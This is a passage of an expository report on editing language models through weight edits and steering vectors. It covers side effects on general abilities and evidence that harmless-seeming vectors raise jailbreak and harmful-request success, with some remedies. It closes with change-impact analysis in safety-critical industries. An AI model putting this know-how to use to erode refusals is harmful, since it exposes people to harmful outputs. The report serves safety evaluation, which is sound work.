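On one of the team's four datasets, Llama-3 gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts, although the edits also succeeded less often there. The team's claim that every method collapses on all four datasets is therefore too strong. Language models have long had trouble with negation, so some errors on negated prompts may predate the edit. In a second test, which avoids that problem, the team asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether the edited statement was true or false. MEMIT's edits had succeeded 93.4% of the time by the usual measure, but the model judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly.

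ROME's method may explain why negation has so little effect. ROME and its relatives compute the key at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so at "Darrieux" it hasn't yet reached "is" or "is not", and the edit adds the same vector in either case. Later layers could still take account of the "not", but the edit isn't optimized to make them do so.

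An edit should also change the facts that follow from the edited one, but mostly it doesn't. Cohen and colleagues' *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp. The model should then also say that Jack is the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. The team built a benchmark of 5,000 such edits, and the prominent methods failed to change the model's knowledge consistently. ROME had the same problem when it failed to carry the Space Needle's new location over to questions about the city.

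Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that edits suppress old knowledge instead of overwriting it, and they use this to explain why ROME and MEMIT don't update related facts. If they are right, an edit meant to remove private or dangerous information may only hide it.

### Finding a fact and changing it are different problems

ROME's designers chose which layer to edit by tracing where the model retrieves a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found almost no relation between how strongly such tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit to that layer worked.

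This is less surprising given that every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose layer 15 contributes 3 points in favour of Seattle and layer 20 contributes nothing. Tracing will point to layer 15. But an edit to layer 20 that adds 4 points for Paris puts Paris ahead by 1, so the edit succeeds even though layer 20 played no part in storing the fact. Tracing shows where the original model's answer comes from, but not where a new contribution could outweigh that answer or what else it would disturb.

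A tracing result in a change record explains why engineers tried a certain layer, but it is weak evidence that the edit works and no evidence that the edit is harmless.

### Steering vectors can backfire on single inputs

A steering vector, which edits activations, may shift a model's behaviour the right way on average but the wrong way on many individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how far steering raised the score of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one, using 500 test examples for each dataset and style of training prompt. The average effect was positive for every style, but between 29% and 43% of examples, depending on the style, moved in the opposite direction. On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, about half did.

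The average effect of an edit can look good even when the edit moves many prompts in the wrong direction. If steering moves 60% of prompts by 2 points in the right direction and 40% by 1 point in the wrong one, the mean effect is still a gain of 0.8 points.

The cause seems to be that developers build the vector by averaging the differences between paired examples. If three pairs have differences of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.4, 0.2). This points broadly the same way as the first two differences but against the third, since its dot product with the third is (−0.8 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.2) = −0.2. An input that resembles the third pair is likely to move the wrong way, and increasing the strength will push it further in that direction.

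*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirms that steering has larger effects and backfires on fewer examples when the individual differences point the same way as their average. The lengths of the differences don't explain the failures. Consistent with this, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation across 50 behaviours between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector worked. A wide separation is therefore no reason for confidence. Agreement in direction is more informative, and engineers can compute it from the training pairs before steering.

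### The first measurements of side effects

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how weight edits affect abilities unrelated to the edited facts in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, then tested the edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic reasoning, dialogue, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Performance fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. It also fell in most cases when a single operation inserted more facts.

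In their most striking result, one edit that changed less than 1% of the weights reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task. That edit used Knowledge Neurons (KN), a method that adds scaled word vectors to a few neurons it has linked to a fact. ROME caused damage much more gradually. The result shows that a single small edit can destroy a model, but it gives little evidence of how often a well-chosen method does so.

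*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the decline edit by edit. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. PMET is another editing method derived from ROME.

| Edits so far | Llama2-7B, ROME | Llama2-7B, MEMIT | Llama2-7B, PMET | Mistral-7B, ROME | Mistral-7B, MEMIT | Mistral-7B, PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
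| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 62.3% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 38.6% | 62.1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 0% | 24.6% | 0% |

Guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, so a model at zero has stopped producing recognisable answers. The decline is abrupt. ROME barely affects either model at 20 edits but has ruined both by 100. A method's effect on one model also predicts little about its effect on another. PMET left Llama2-7B almost unchanged after 1,000 edits but destroyed Mistral-7B within 20. MMLU did not reveal the early damage to Mistral. After ten PMET edits, the model's MMLU score had fallen by only 0.3 points, while its score on a test of common sense had dropped from 69.5% to 37.9%.

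A model can also start giving wrong answers before its text stops making sense. After 50 ROME edits, Llama2-7B answered an arithmetic problem about software downloads in fluent English, with a line of working, but got 9 instead of 366. After 100 edits, it wrote strings of fours. After 10,000 edits, the models that Li and colleagues tested returned empty or random text.

Three further conclusions from their paper are much less secure.

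The first claim, that larger models suffer less from editing, conflicts with some of the team's own results. The team edited Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Ten ROME edits left the 1-billion model's MMLU score unchanged at 25.5% but cut the 12-billion model's from 26.2% to 2.6%. All the unedited Pythia models scored close to chance, so the test could show only whether the edited models still produced answers. The paper also prints identical MEMIT results for two model sizes, which looks like a copying error.

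The second claim is that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, slows the decline. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama2-7B had kept more of its arithmetic ability than the raw version. But after 100 edits, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored zero on all four of the team's ability tests, while the raw version still scored 24.6% on MMLU. The ROME results for the two Llama models are also suspiciously alike. The models solved 20.3% and 14.4% of a set of arithmetic problems before editing, and both solved exactly 15.3% after a single edit.

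The third finding is that even a few dozen edits compromise safety. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over popular misconceptions, Llama2-7B-chat fell from 30.2% to 25.0% after 50 ROME edits. Results on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, are harder to interpret. Several badly damaged models scored exactly 43.3% or 56.7%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if some models labelled every statement hateful and the others labelled every statement not hateful. Mistral's apparent improvement from 42.5% to 56.7% after 100 ROME edits probably comes from giving every statement the same label. Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so these results don't show how editing affects refusals.

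### Methods that constrain the edit

Newer methods try to limit the damage by restricting where an edit can act. Gu and colleagues proposed an early one, RECT, which keeps the entries of an update that change their weights most proportionally and sets the rest to zero. It reduced side effects and kept more than 94% of the editing performance. But in later tests by Liu, Liu and Li, RECT's efficacy was zero after 5,000 sequential edits.

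AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) has been more influential. It collects keys from knowledge the model should keep, finds the directions none of them use (their *null space*), and lets the edit respond only to those directions.

Suppose, for example, that every key worth protecting has the form (a, b, 0), and the fact to be edited has the key k = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The permitted edit uses only the input's third number, x₃, and changes the output by 1.25 × x₃ times the desired correction. For k, the multiplier is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so the output gets the full correction. Every protected key has x₃ = 0, so its output doesn't change at all, however large the edit.

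Liu, Liu and Li point out that in real models the true null space typically contains only zero, meaning that protected keys use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats the directions they hardly use as unused. In the example, a protected key's third number might actually be 0.01. One edit would then disturb it by only 0.0125 of a correction, but 100 edits pushing the same way would disturb it by 1.25. When the team measured this leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it kept growing, and AlphaEdit often leaked more than MEMIT, which has no null-space constraint.

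Suresh and Hariharan repeated and extended Fang and colleagues' original AlphaEdit experiments. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, in batches of 100, efficacy reached 99.3% and specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. Both results were close to those in the original paper. General abilities held up until about 3,000 edits. By 5,000, efficacy was close to 50% on all four models tested, which is chance level on Suresh and Hariharan's looser measure. By 10,000, Llama3-8B's MMLU score had dropped from roughly 0.6 to 0.1. Its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound alarming also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

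AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with efficacy of 49% and 45% on CounterFact. This is probably because Phi-3 merges matrices that the editing code handles separately, and Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP after the edit has acted on it. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text while scoring well on probabilities, so a team that measured only probabilities would have missed the problem. They couldn't establish whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused it.

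Liu, Liu and Li's BetaEdit penalises the leakage directly and adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set. After 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, its efficacy by the stricter measure was still 73.2%, while AlphaEdit and every other method in the comparison had fallen to zero. The edited model scored 57.4% on MMLU. This is a real advance on the 2024 models that broke down within 100 edits.

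BetaEdit still changes more than intended. The model correctly answered 21.8% of the unrelated CounterFact prompts before editing and 10.2% after 10,000 edits, a drop of more than half, while its MMLU score stayed fairly high. BetaEdit also works less well when several edits concern the same subject, or when a prompt is more complicated than a simple statement about one thing.

Results on long edit sequences are not entirely consistent. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, Suresh and Hariharan measured an efficacy of 48.3%, while Liu, Liu and Li measured 95.9% on a harder test. Suresh and Hariharan also saw efficacy recover to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. The studies used different batch sizes, so the point of collapse probably depends on the procedure as well as the model. *FedAlphaEdit* (October 2026) lists two further successors to AlphaEdit, EvoEdit and LOKI,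 and still describes the null space as approximate.

### Which facts cause damage and which suffer it

*Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of where edits cause damage. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts about artificial worlds of 200 entities and 50 relations, until the models had memorised about 99% of the facts. Because the researchers knew everything the models had learned, they could check every fact after each ROME edit.

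Nearly all the damage fell on other facts about the same subject. In a 24-layer model, ROME made the new answer the model's first choice in 95.1% of edits. Only 16.5% of the subject's other facts survived, compared with 99.8% of facts that shared the edited relation but had a different subject. The cause is again the position of the key, which the model computes before it processes the relation in the question. Every question about that subject therefore triggers the edit.

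In the world where a few entities had many connections, as in real life, editing a well-connected subject did the most harm. The correlation between a subject's number of connections and the total damage was between 0.82 and 0.94, partly because a subject with more facts has more facts that an edit can damage. In a world with evenly spread connections, the correlation was only about 0.3. Edits that required a larger change to the model's representation of the subject also tended to do more harm.

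An edit was more likely to break another fact about the same subject if that fact's relation was similar to the edited one, or if a small change in the subject's representation produced a large change in the answer. The paper also gives crowding as a cause, meaning that the answer lies close to many others in the model's internal space, but the differences for crowding are small and are reversed in one model.

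These models are tiny, and each of their facts is only three tokens long. ROME also includes a term that protects a general description of the subject, which should help in a real model. But *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) found in an artificial task that an edit distorts how a model represents entities other than the target, which harms both recall and reasoning. The paper also reports signs of the same effect in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

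Reviewers can find likely damage more easily by checking other facts about the subject of the edit. If an edit changes who runs a well-known company, the facts most at risk are the company's founders, headquarters and products, and a random sample of questions will cover almost none of them.

### Is it enough to make only a few edits to a large model?

A developer who wants to use weight edits could reasonably reply that most of these failures come from hundreds or thousands of edits, or from crude methods such as KN. A company would make a few edits to a large, instruction-tuned model, and benchmark scores usually stay about the same then.

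The results do support the claim that a few edits do little damage. Li and colleagues found that up to ten edits with ROME or MEMIT hardly changed any score on the two 7-billion-weight base models they followed, and Yang and colleagues found that single edits had only minor effects on locality. The exceptions were KN and PMET on Mistral, but even a basic test would reveal those failures.

Model size is a weaker defence, because these weight-editing experiments tested only open models, mostly with 8 billion weights or fewer and none with more than 12 billion. They don't show how a leading commercial model would respond. Such a model might have more capacity to keep facts separate, but its design might also break the method's assumptions, as the designs of Phi-3 and Gemma-2 do. The case for instruction tuning rests on the mixed results above.

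A stable benchmark score is good evidence that an edited model hasn't collapsed. The larger difficulty is that it is almost no evidence about the edited subject's other facts, or about related facts that should have changed and didn't. The version of MMLU that Li and colleagues used has 14,079 questions. Suppose ten edits each damage five other facts about their subjects. Even if the test included a question on each of those 50 facts, the score would fall by less than 0.4 points, and in practice it would cover very few of them.

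The count of edits has to include every edit made since the last full training run. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, success under realistic conditions averaged about 10%. In a smaller test with MEMIT, each new batch of edits weakened the earlier ones. If ten teams each made ten ROME edits to the same copy of Llama2-7B, each team could truthfully report that ten edits are harmless, but the model would score 0.1% on MMLU after all 100.

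## Can a harmless-looking edit weaken a model's safety behaviour?

Yes, it can. Researchers have steered open models to be more helpful, or just to write JSON, and the models then answered harmful requests they used to refuse. Even random vectors can have this effect. Other vectors make a model refuse more requests, including ones it should answer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from activation edits. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* reported a loss of safety after a few dozen weight edits, but its benchmarks did not test refusals.

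Most of these studies measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. Some requests are plain, while others use a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's refusals.

### Vectors for compliance and JSON output

Xiong and colleagues studied a setting in which a developer steers a model to make it more useful, and attackers can only send prompts and read the answers. They built one vector to make models more compliant, using 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing reply. They built the JSON vector described earlier from 400 prompts. Both vectors worked as intended when tested on 100 new prompts each.

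| Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-7B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, unedited model | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless requests refused, with the compliance vector | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Valid JSON, unedited model | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Valid JSON, with the JSON vector | 74% | 69% | 81% |

The compliance vector also improved general answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, in all three models, so a developer who tested only usefulness would not have noticed a problem.

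The team then sent the models 400 undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, though unrelated to refusals, raised the rate on Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%.

Adaptive attacks, which are programs that keep rewriting a harmful request in response to the model's answers, succeeded even more often. One of them succeeded on 77% of the requests against the unedited Llama-2, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The unedited model was already weak against this attack, but the compliance vector reduced the share of failed attacks from 23% to 5%.

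Results for two other adaptive attacks changed in the same direction, but they are much weaker evidence because the team ran these attacks on only 50 requests. With the JSON vector, for example, one attack's success rate rose from 10% to 14%, a difference of two requests.

In a later version of the study, Xiong and colleagues report the same kind of damage from vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

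### Random directions and unrelated traits

Adding a vector can weaken refusals even if, unlike a compliance vector, it has no obvious connection to them. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) started with models that refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, another safety benchmark, and added vectors pointing in random directions. Harmful answers rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over 1,000 random directions and all 100 requests was 4.6%.

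These edits were strong, with each vector three quarters as long as the average activation it was added to. But the model's score on MMLU, a general exam, fell by less than 1%, so a capability test would have given almost no warning.

The team also tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can label. The average was again 4.6%. The most harmful features had innocent labels, such as "brand identity". The worst, a feature for modal verbs, worked on 35 of the 100 requests. When the researchers used the brand identity feature through Goodfire's public steering service, with its default settings, the model gave a disclaimer, then wrote the scam email they had asked for.

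They also report that 817 of the 1,000 features broke at least one refusal. This adds little information beyond the average, because if every answer had an independent 4.6% chance of being harmful, about 99% of features would break at least one refusal in 100 attempts. More usefully, they found that features that broke refusals in one category of harm seldom did so in another. A vector can therefore look safe on a few harmful prompts and still break refusals on others.

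Developers seldom steer in random directions, so an audit of ordinary steering vectors better reflects practice. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

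A trait's name was only a rough guide to the effect of steering towards it on safety. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to attack, as one might expect. But a vector for self-awareness raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak, and to 80% with a simple one. A vector for coordinating with other AIs made models safer. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made models safer, but it made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. Most shifts in attack success rate were below 15 percentage points for plain harmful requests, but they were much larger with simple jailbreaks.

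A developer could try to avoid the problem by explicitly protecting refusals. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested this with five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion weights. Each method was meant to stop the models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while preserving their refusals of harmful requests.

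On plain harmful requests, the precaution mostly worked. With one simple method, the safety score of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, which was not statistically significant. When the same kind of request came with a jailbreak, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Scores on jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by between 5 and 30 points. The methods that most reduced unnecessary refusals often caused the largest drops in jailbreak scores.

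Refusals are only one part of safety. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tests five steering methods on 17 datasets covering seven areas, from bias to moral judgement. It measures side effects by *entanglement*, the root mean square of the score changes outside the area being steered. If one score out of four changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is 10 points. Improvements count as much as declines, so high entanglement means that an edit changed the model's behaviour in other areas, but not necessarily for the worse.

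Average entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement. It stayed below 2% for reasoning, which is another reason not to rely on capability benchmarks. Some effects also went in opposite directions in different models. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B choose left-leaning opinions more often, while it made Llama-3.1-8B choose right-leaning ones more often.

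### Why refusals weaken

The first few words of an answer may partly explain this. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, while one that begins with "Sure" usually continues with help. A vector that makes the apology less likely can therefore change the whole answer. JSON output begins with a bracket, so it can't open with the usual apology.

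Xiong and colleagues compared the predictions of the original and steered models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and then stabilised. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the early change causes the harmful answer.

A second explanation is geometric. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues found that models represent refusal largely as a direction in activation space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. A steering vector meant for something else may point partly against the refusal direction. The usual measure of this overlap is the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

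An invented example shows how much a small overlap with the refusal direction can matter. Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses if the score is above 1. Plain harmful requests score 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the model answers 2.3% of them. A developer adds a vector of strength 8 whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.2. This changes every score by 8 × −0.2 = −1.6. The average drops to 1.4, and the model now answers 34% of plain harmful requests.

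The table adds two more groups with the same spread. Harmful requests with a jailbreak score 2 on average, and harmless requests score −2.

| Cosine with the refusal direction | Change in score | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 2.3% | 16% | 0.1% |
| −0.05 | −0.4 | 5.5% | 27% | Almost none |
| −0.2 | −1.6 | 34% | 73% | Almost none |
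| +0.2 | +1.6 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 8% |

The second row resembles what Goyal and Daumé found. The edit raises the success rate of plain requests by about 3 points and that of jailbreaks by 12, because a jailbreak starts closer to the threshold. In a real model, they found that the activations for jailbroken requests lie close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to jailbroken ones. The last row resembles the effect of the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which made models safer but less useful.

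There is good evidence that a steering vector's effect on safety depends on its overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models that Li and colleagues audited, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 under one type of jailbreak. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, each 0.1 decrease in cosine was associated with a 19-point increase in attack success per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no relation.

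But overlap with this one direction can't be the whole explanation. In the invented example, removing the overlap from the vector would bring the failure rate back to exactly 2.3%. When the auditors removed it from real vectors, the average shift in attack success shrank by only about 15–25% in the five larger models. The auditors suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful features and a known refusal direction, which also suggests that other directions are involved.

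Random vectors can let more harmful requests through on average, even though they are as likely to strengthen refusals as to weaken them. Suppose a random vector moves the refusal score in the example by 0.8, up or down with equal chance. A downward move lets 12% of plain harmful requests through, and an upward move lets 0.3% through. The average is about 6%, well above the original 2.3%. Because the model already refused nearly all of these requests, an upward move can reduce the rate by at most 2.3 percentage points, while a downward move can increase it by much more.

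### Can developers remove the safety cost?

The simplest remedy is to include safety in the examples that define the vector. Xiong and colleagues made a second compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with willing answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. On plain requests to Llama-3, the attack success rate was 5% with this vector, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% for the unedited model in this comparison. Under an adaptive attack, the rates were 76% with the new vector, 93% with the original and 73% for the unedited model.

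This result is encouraging but covers only one model. Llama-3 initially refused only 2% of harmless requests, which left little room for it to become more helpful, so the test gives little evidence of how much usefulness the safer vector keeps. Goyal and Daumé also added refusals of harmful requests to their examples, but their models still became easier to jailbreak.

The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). For each steering vector, Li and Kasneci use an optimiser to search for a direction to subtract, rather than assuming it is the known refusal direction. The search aims to make the steered model at least as likely as the original to begin refusing a harmful request. It must also keep the vector close to its intended effect and not increase refusals of harmless requests.

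The table gives attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven kinds of test, from plain requests to adaptive attacks.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the known refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

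The corrected vectors made both Qwen models safer than they had been before any edit. The benefit extended to three attacks that were not used in the optimisation. On average, the vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. The largest increase in refusals over the unedited model was 3.2 points, on harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous.

"Separable" is a slight overstatement here. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one Llama vector, the model's refusal rate on the harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points, and the intended trait was weaker than in the unedited model. The harmful part of a vector can therefore be removed, but only by a search that also protects the useful part.

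The traits they steered did not include willingness to answer. A vector meant to reduce refusals may be much harder to correct, because its intended effect and its harm to safety both depend on the model's refusal mechanism. This type of vector did the most damage in the tests by Xiong and colleagues.

Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering, which acts only on certain prompts, usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and the side effects. It worked poorly for reducing bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the steering was applied too often. In Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still left the model partly jailbroken and much more biased.

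Applying an edit only under certain conditions limits how many users it affects, but may do little against an attacker, who can choose a prompt that meets those conditions. For example, if a steering vector for JSON output switches on whenever a user asks for JSON, an attacker can activate it by asking for JSON.

Siu and colleagues also tested a less demanding precaution, which is to reject any vector that changes the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. But the filter made some vectors less effective, and it can't detect harm that appears only on unusual prompts.

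### Is steering riskier than fine-tuning?

A developer who switches from steering to fine-tuning because of these results may run into the same problem. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. They also cite work by Razin and colleagues on preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. This training can make a model less safe even when it is meant to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests.

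The fairest comparison of steering and fine-tuning would use each to pursue the same harmless goal, such as JSON output, until both worked equally well, and then measure refusals. None of these steering studies does this. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it starts from a harmful goal. Emergent misalignment is a known effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated areas.

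Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They then ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same prompts, averaged the differences between their activations, and used the result to steer the original model. Without steering, the original model gave almost no harmful answers. The fine-tuned model gave many, and the steered model gave even more overall. The steered model's harmful answers also contained less stray code, which would make them more usable.

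This doesn't show that steering is generally worse. The steered model had the higher rate in only eight of the 16 categories of harm. The team also added the vector at three times the strength of the average difference it came from, so the two versions were not compared at equal strength. And since the vector came from deliberately harmful training, the result is weak evidence about edits with a harmless purpose.

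The evidence supports giving a steering vector the same safety checks as a fine-tuned model, even if the vector took an hour to make and changed no weights, though it doesn't justify treating steering as more dangerous than fine-tuning.

### Do the results apply to commercial models?

Most of the models in these studies are open, have 14 billion weights or fewer, and date from 2023 or 2024. However, the audit tested models with up to 32 billion weights, Korznikov and colleagues included one with 70 billion, and Cao and colleagues used a fairly recent model. Leading commercial models have had different safety training, and their safety behaviour may be harder to weaken.

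A model's size alone doesn't seem to offer much protection, at least within the range tested. In the audited Qwen2.5 models, the average shift in attack success under one jailbreak grew from 3.3 points at 3 billion weights to 17.9 points at 32 billion. Under the other jailbreak, it peaked at 20.6 points at 14 billion weights and was 12.7 points at 32 billion.

Commercial services also have defences outside the model. For example, Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 could stop a harmful request whatever a steering vector did to the model. These studies attacked models without such defences, so their figures probably overstate how often an attack would succeed against a product that has them. The figures are more relevant to companies that serve an open model with few other defences.

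It is even less clear how far the results apply to weight edits, because none of these studies measured refusals after a ROME edit. A single ROME edit should affect far fewer harmful requests than a steering vector that acts on every input, because ROME acts mainly on prompts that mention the edited subject. A weight edit that acts on every input, such as a converted steering vector, would not be limited in this way.

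The exact figures also depend on the automated judges used to label each answer as a refusal or as harmful. Xiong and colleagues used two judges to measure Llama-3's refusals on another set of harmful requests. The compliance vector reduced refusals from 25% to 11% according to one judge and from 86% to 30% according to the other. Refusals fell by both measures, but the rates before the edit differed widely. Human checks can help, as when Korznikov and colleagues confirmed that 94% of the answers their judge had marked as harmful really were. But the studies used different judges and different requests, so a rate of 5% in one and 12% in another doesn't show which edit is safer.

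## How do safety-critical industries approve software changes?

Before changing software for aircraft, medical devices or cars, companies work out what else the change could affect, which they call change impact analysis. They use the result to determine which parts of the system they must test again and which can keep their earlier approval. This method depends on knowing how the parts connect. Nobody knows this in enough detail for a large language model, so only some of the method applies to model edits.

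### How change impact analysis works

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. It sorts software into levels by how dangerous a failure would be, and the higher levels require more verification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way to satisfy its rules. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that modifies previously approved software analyses the extent and impact of the change and "what verification is required", then carries out that verification.

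The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order the agency replaced in 2018, describes the analysis in more detail. Engineers trace the change through the requirements, design, code and tests. They also check whether it alters the flow of data or control between components, or uses up spare memory or processing time. Under the order, software counts as unaffected only if it was not changed itself and the change did not affect it through any of these routes.

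Suppose, for example, that engineers correct the formula an aircraft uses to calculate its altitude.

| Component | Connection to the change | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude calculation | Changed | Verify it in full, including how much of its code the tests exercise |
| Altitude display | Uses the result | Test the connection and the display's own requirements |
| Low-altitude warning | Uses the result | Test the connection and the warning's own requirements |
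| Cabin lights | None | Keep the earlier approval |

The last row holds only if the new formula doesn't slow a processor it shares with the lights. This is why the FAA's list includes timing and the order treats a spare margin below 10% as a possible safety concern.

The analysis also determines whether a change is major or minor. Most of the FAA's criteria concern the change's consequences, such as a heavier pilot workload or a different warning, rather than the number of lines of code changed. The items to check include gains, filters and limits, each of which may be a single number, like the strength of a steering vector. A company can make a minor change without further oversight, but it still has to verify and document the change.

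Even unchanged software may need a new assessment if its use changes. The FAA's example is a computer that measures airspeed and altitude, approved for piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet and then installed in a jet flying at 50,000 feet. Similarly, a steering vector that passed its tests in a writing assistant would need new ones before a company used it in a medical chatbot.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to check whether a change could create a new hazard or interfere with an existing safeguard, and then to repeat any verification that the change has invalidated. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires an impact analysis for each change request before authorised people accept, reject or postpone it. The standard also covers calibration data, the numbers that tune a car's software without altering its code.

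For ordinary information systems, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* has one control for deciding whether to approve a change (CM-3) and another for analysing its impact (CM-4). The decision must take security and privacy into account. Open Security Architecture lists two additions to CM-4 for higher-risk systems: analysing the change in a separate test environment first, and verifying afterwards that the affected safeguards still work. For a language model, the second addition would mean repeating refusal tests even after an edit meant only to change the output format.

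### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Reviewing every change in full becomes expensive when a company makes many similar ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with medical devices that use machine learning, because their makers want to retrain them as new data arrive. A significant change to a device normally requires a new marketing submission. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission.

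The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The reissued guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts that FDA officials explained in a January webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025).

1. Description of modifications. The manufacturer lists each planned change and states whether people or an automatic process will make it, and whether it will apply to every device or only to some. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.
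2. Modification protocol. For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. A table links every change to the methods that apply to it.
3. Impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another, what they do together and whether they affect the device's other functions.

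The impact assessment compares each changed version with the unmodified device, which guards against gradual decline. If each of ten updates lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, each loss would look small, but the last version would be five points less accurate than the device the FDA had approved.
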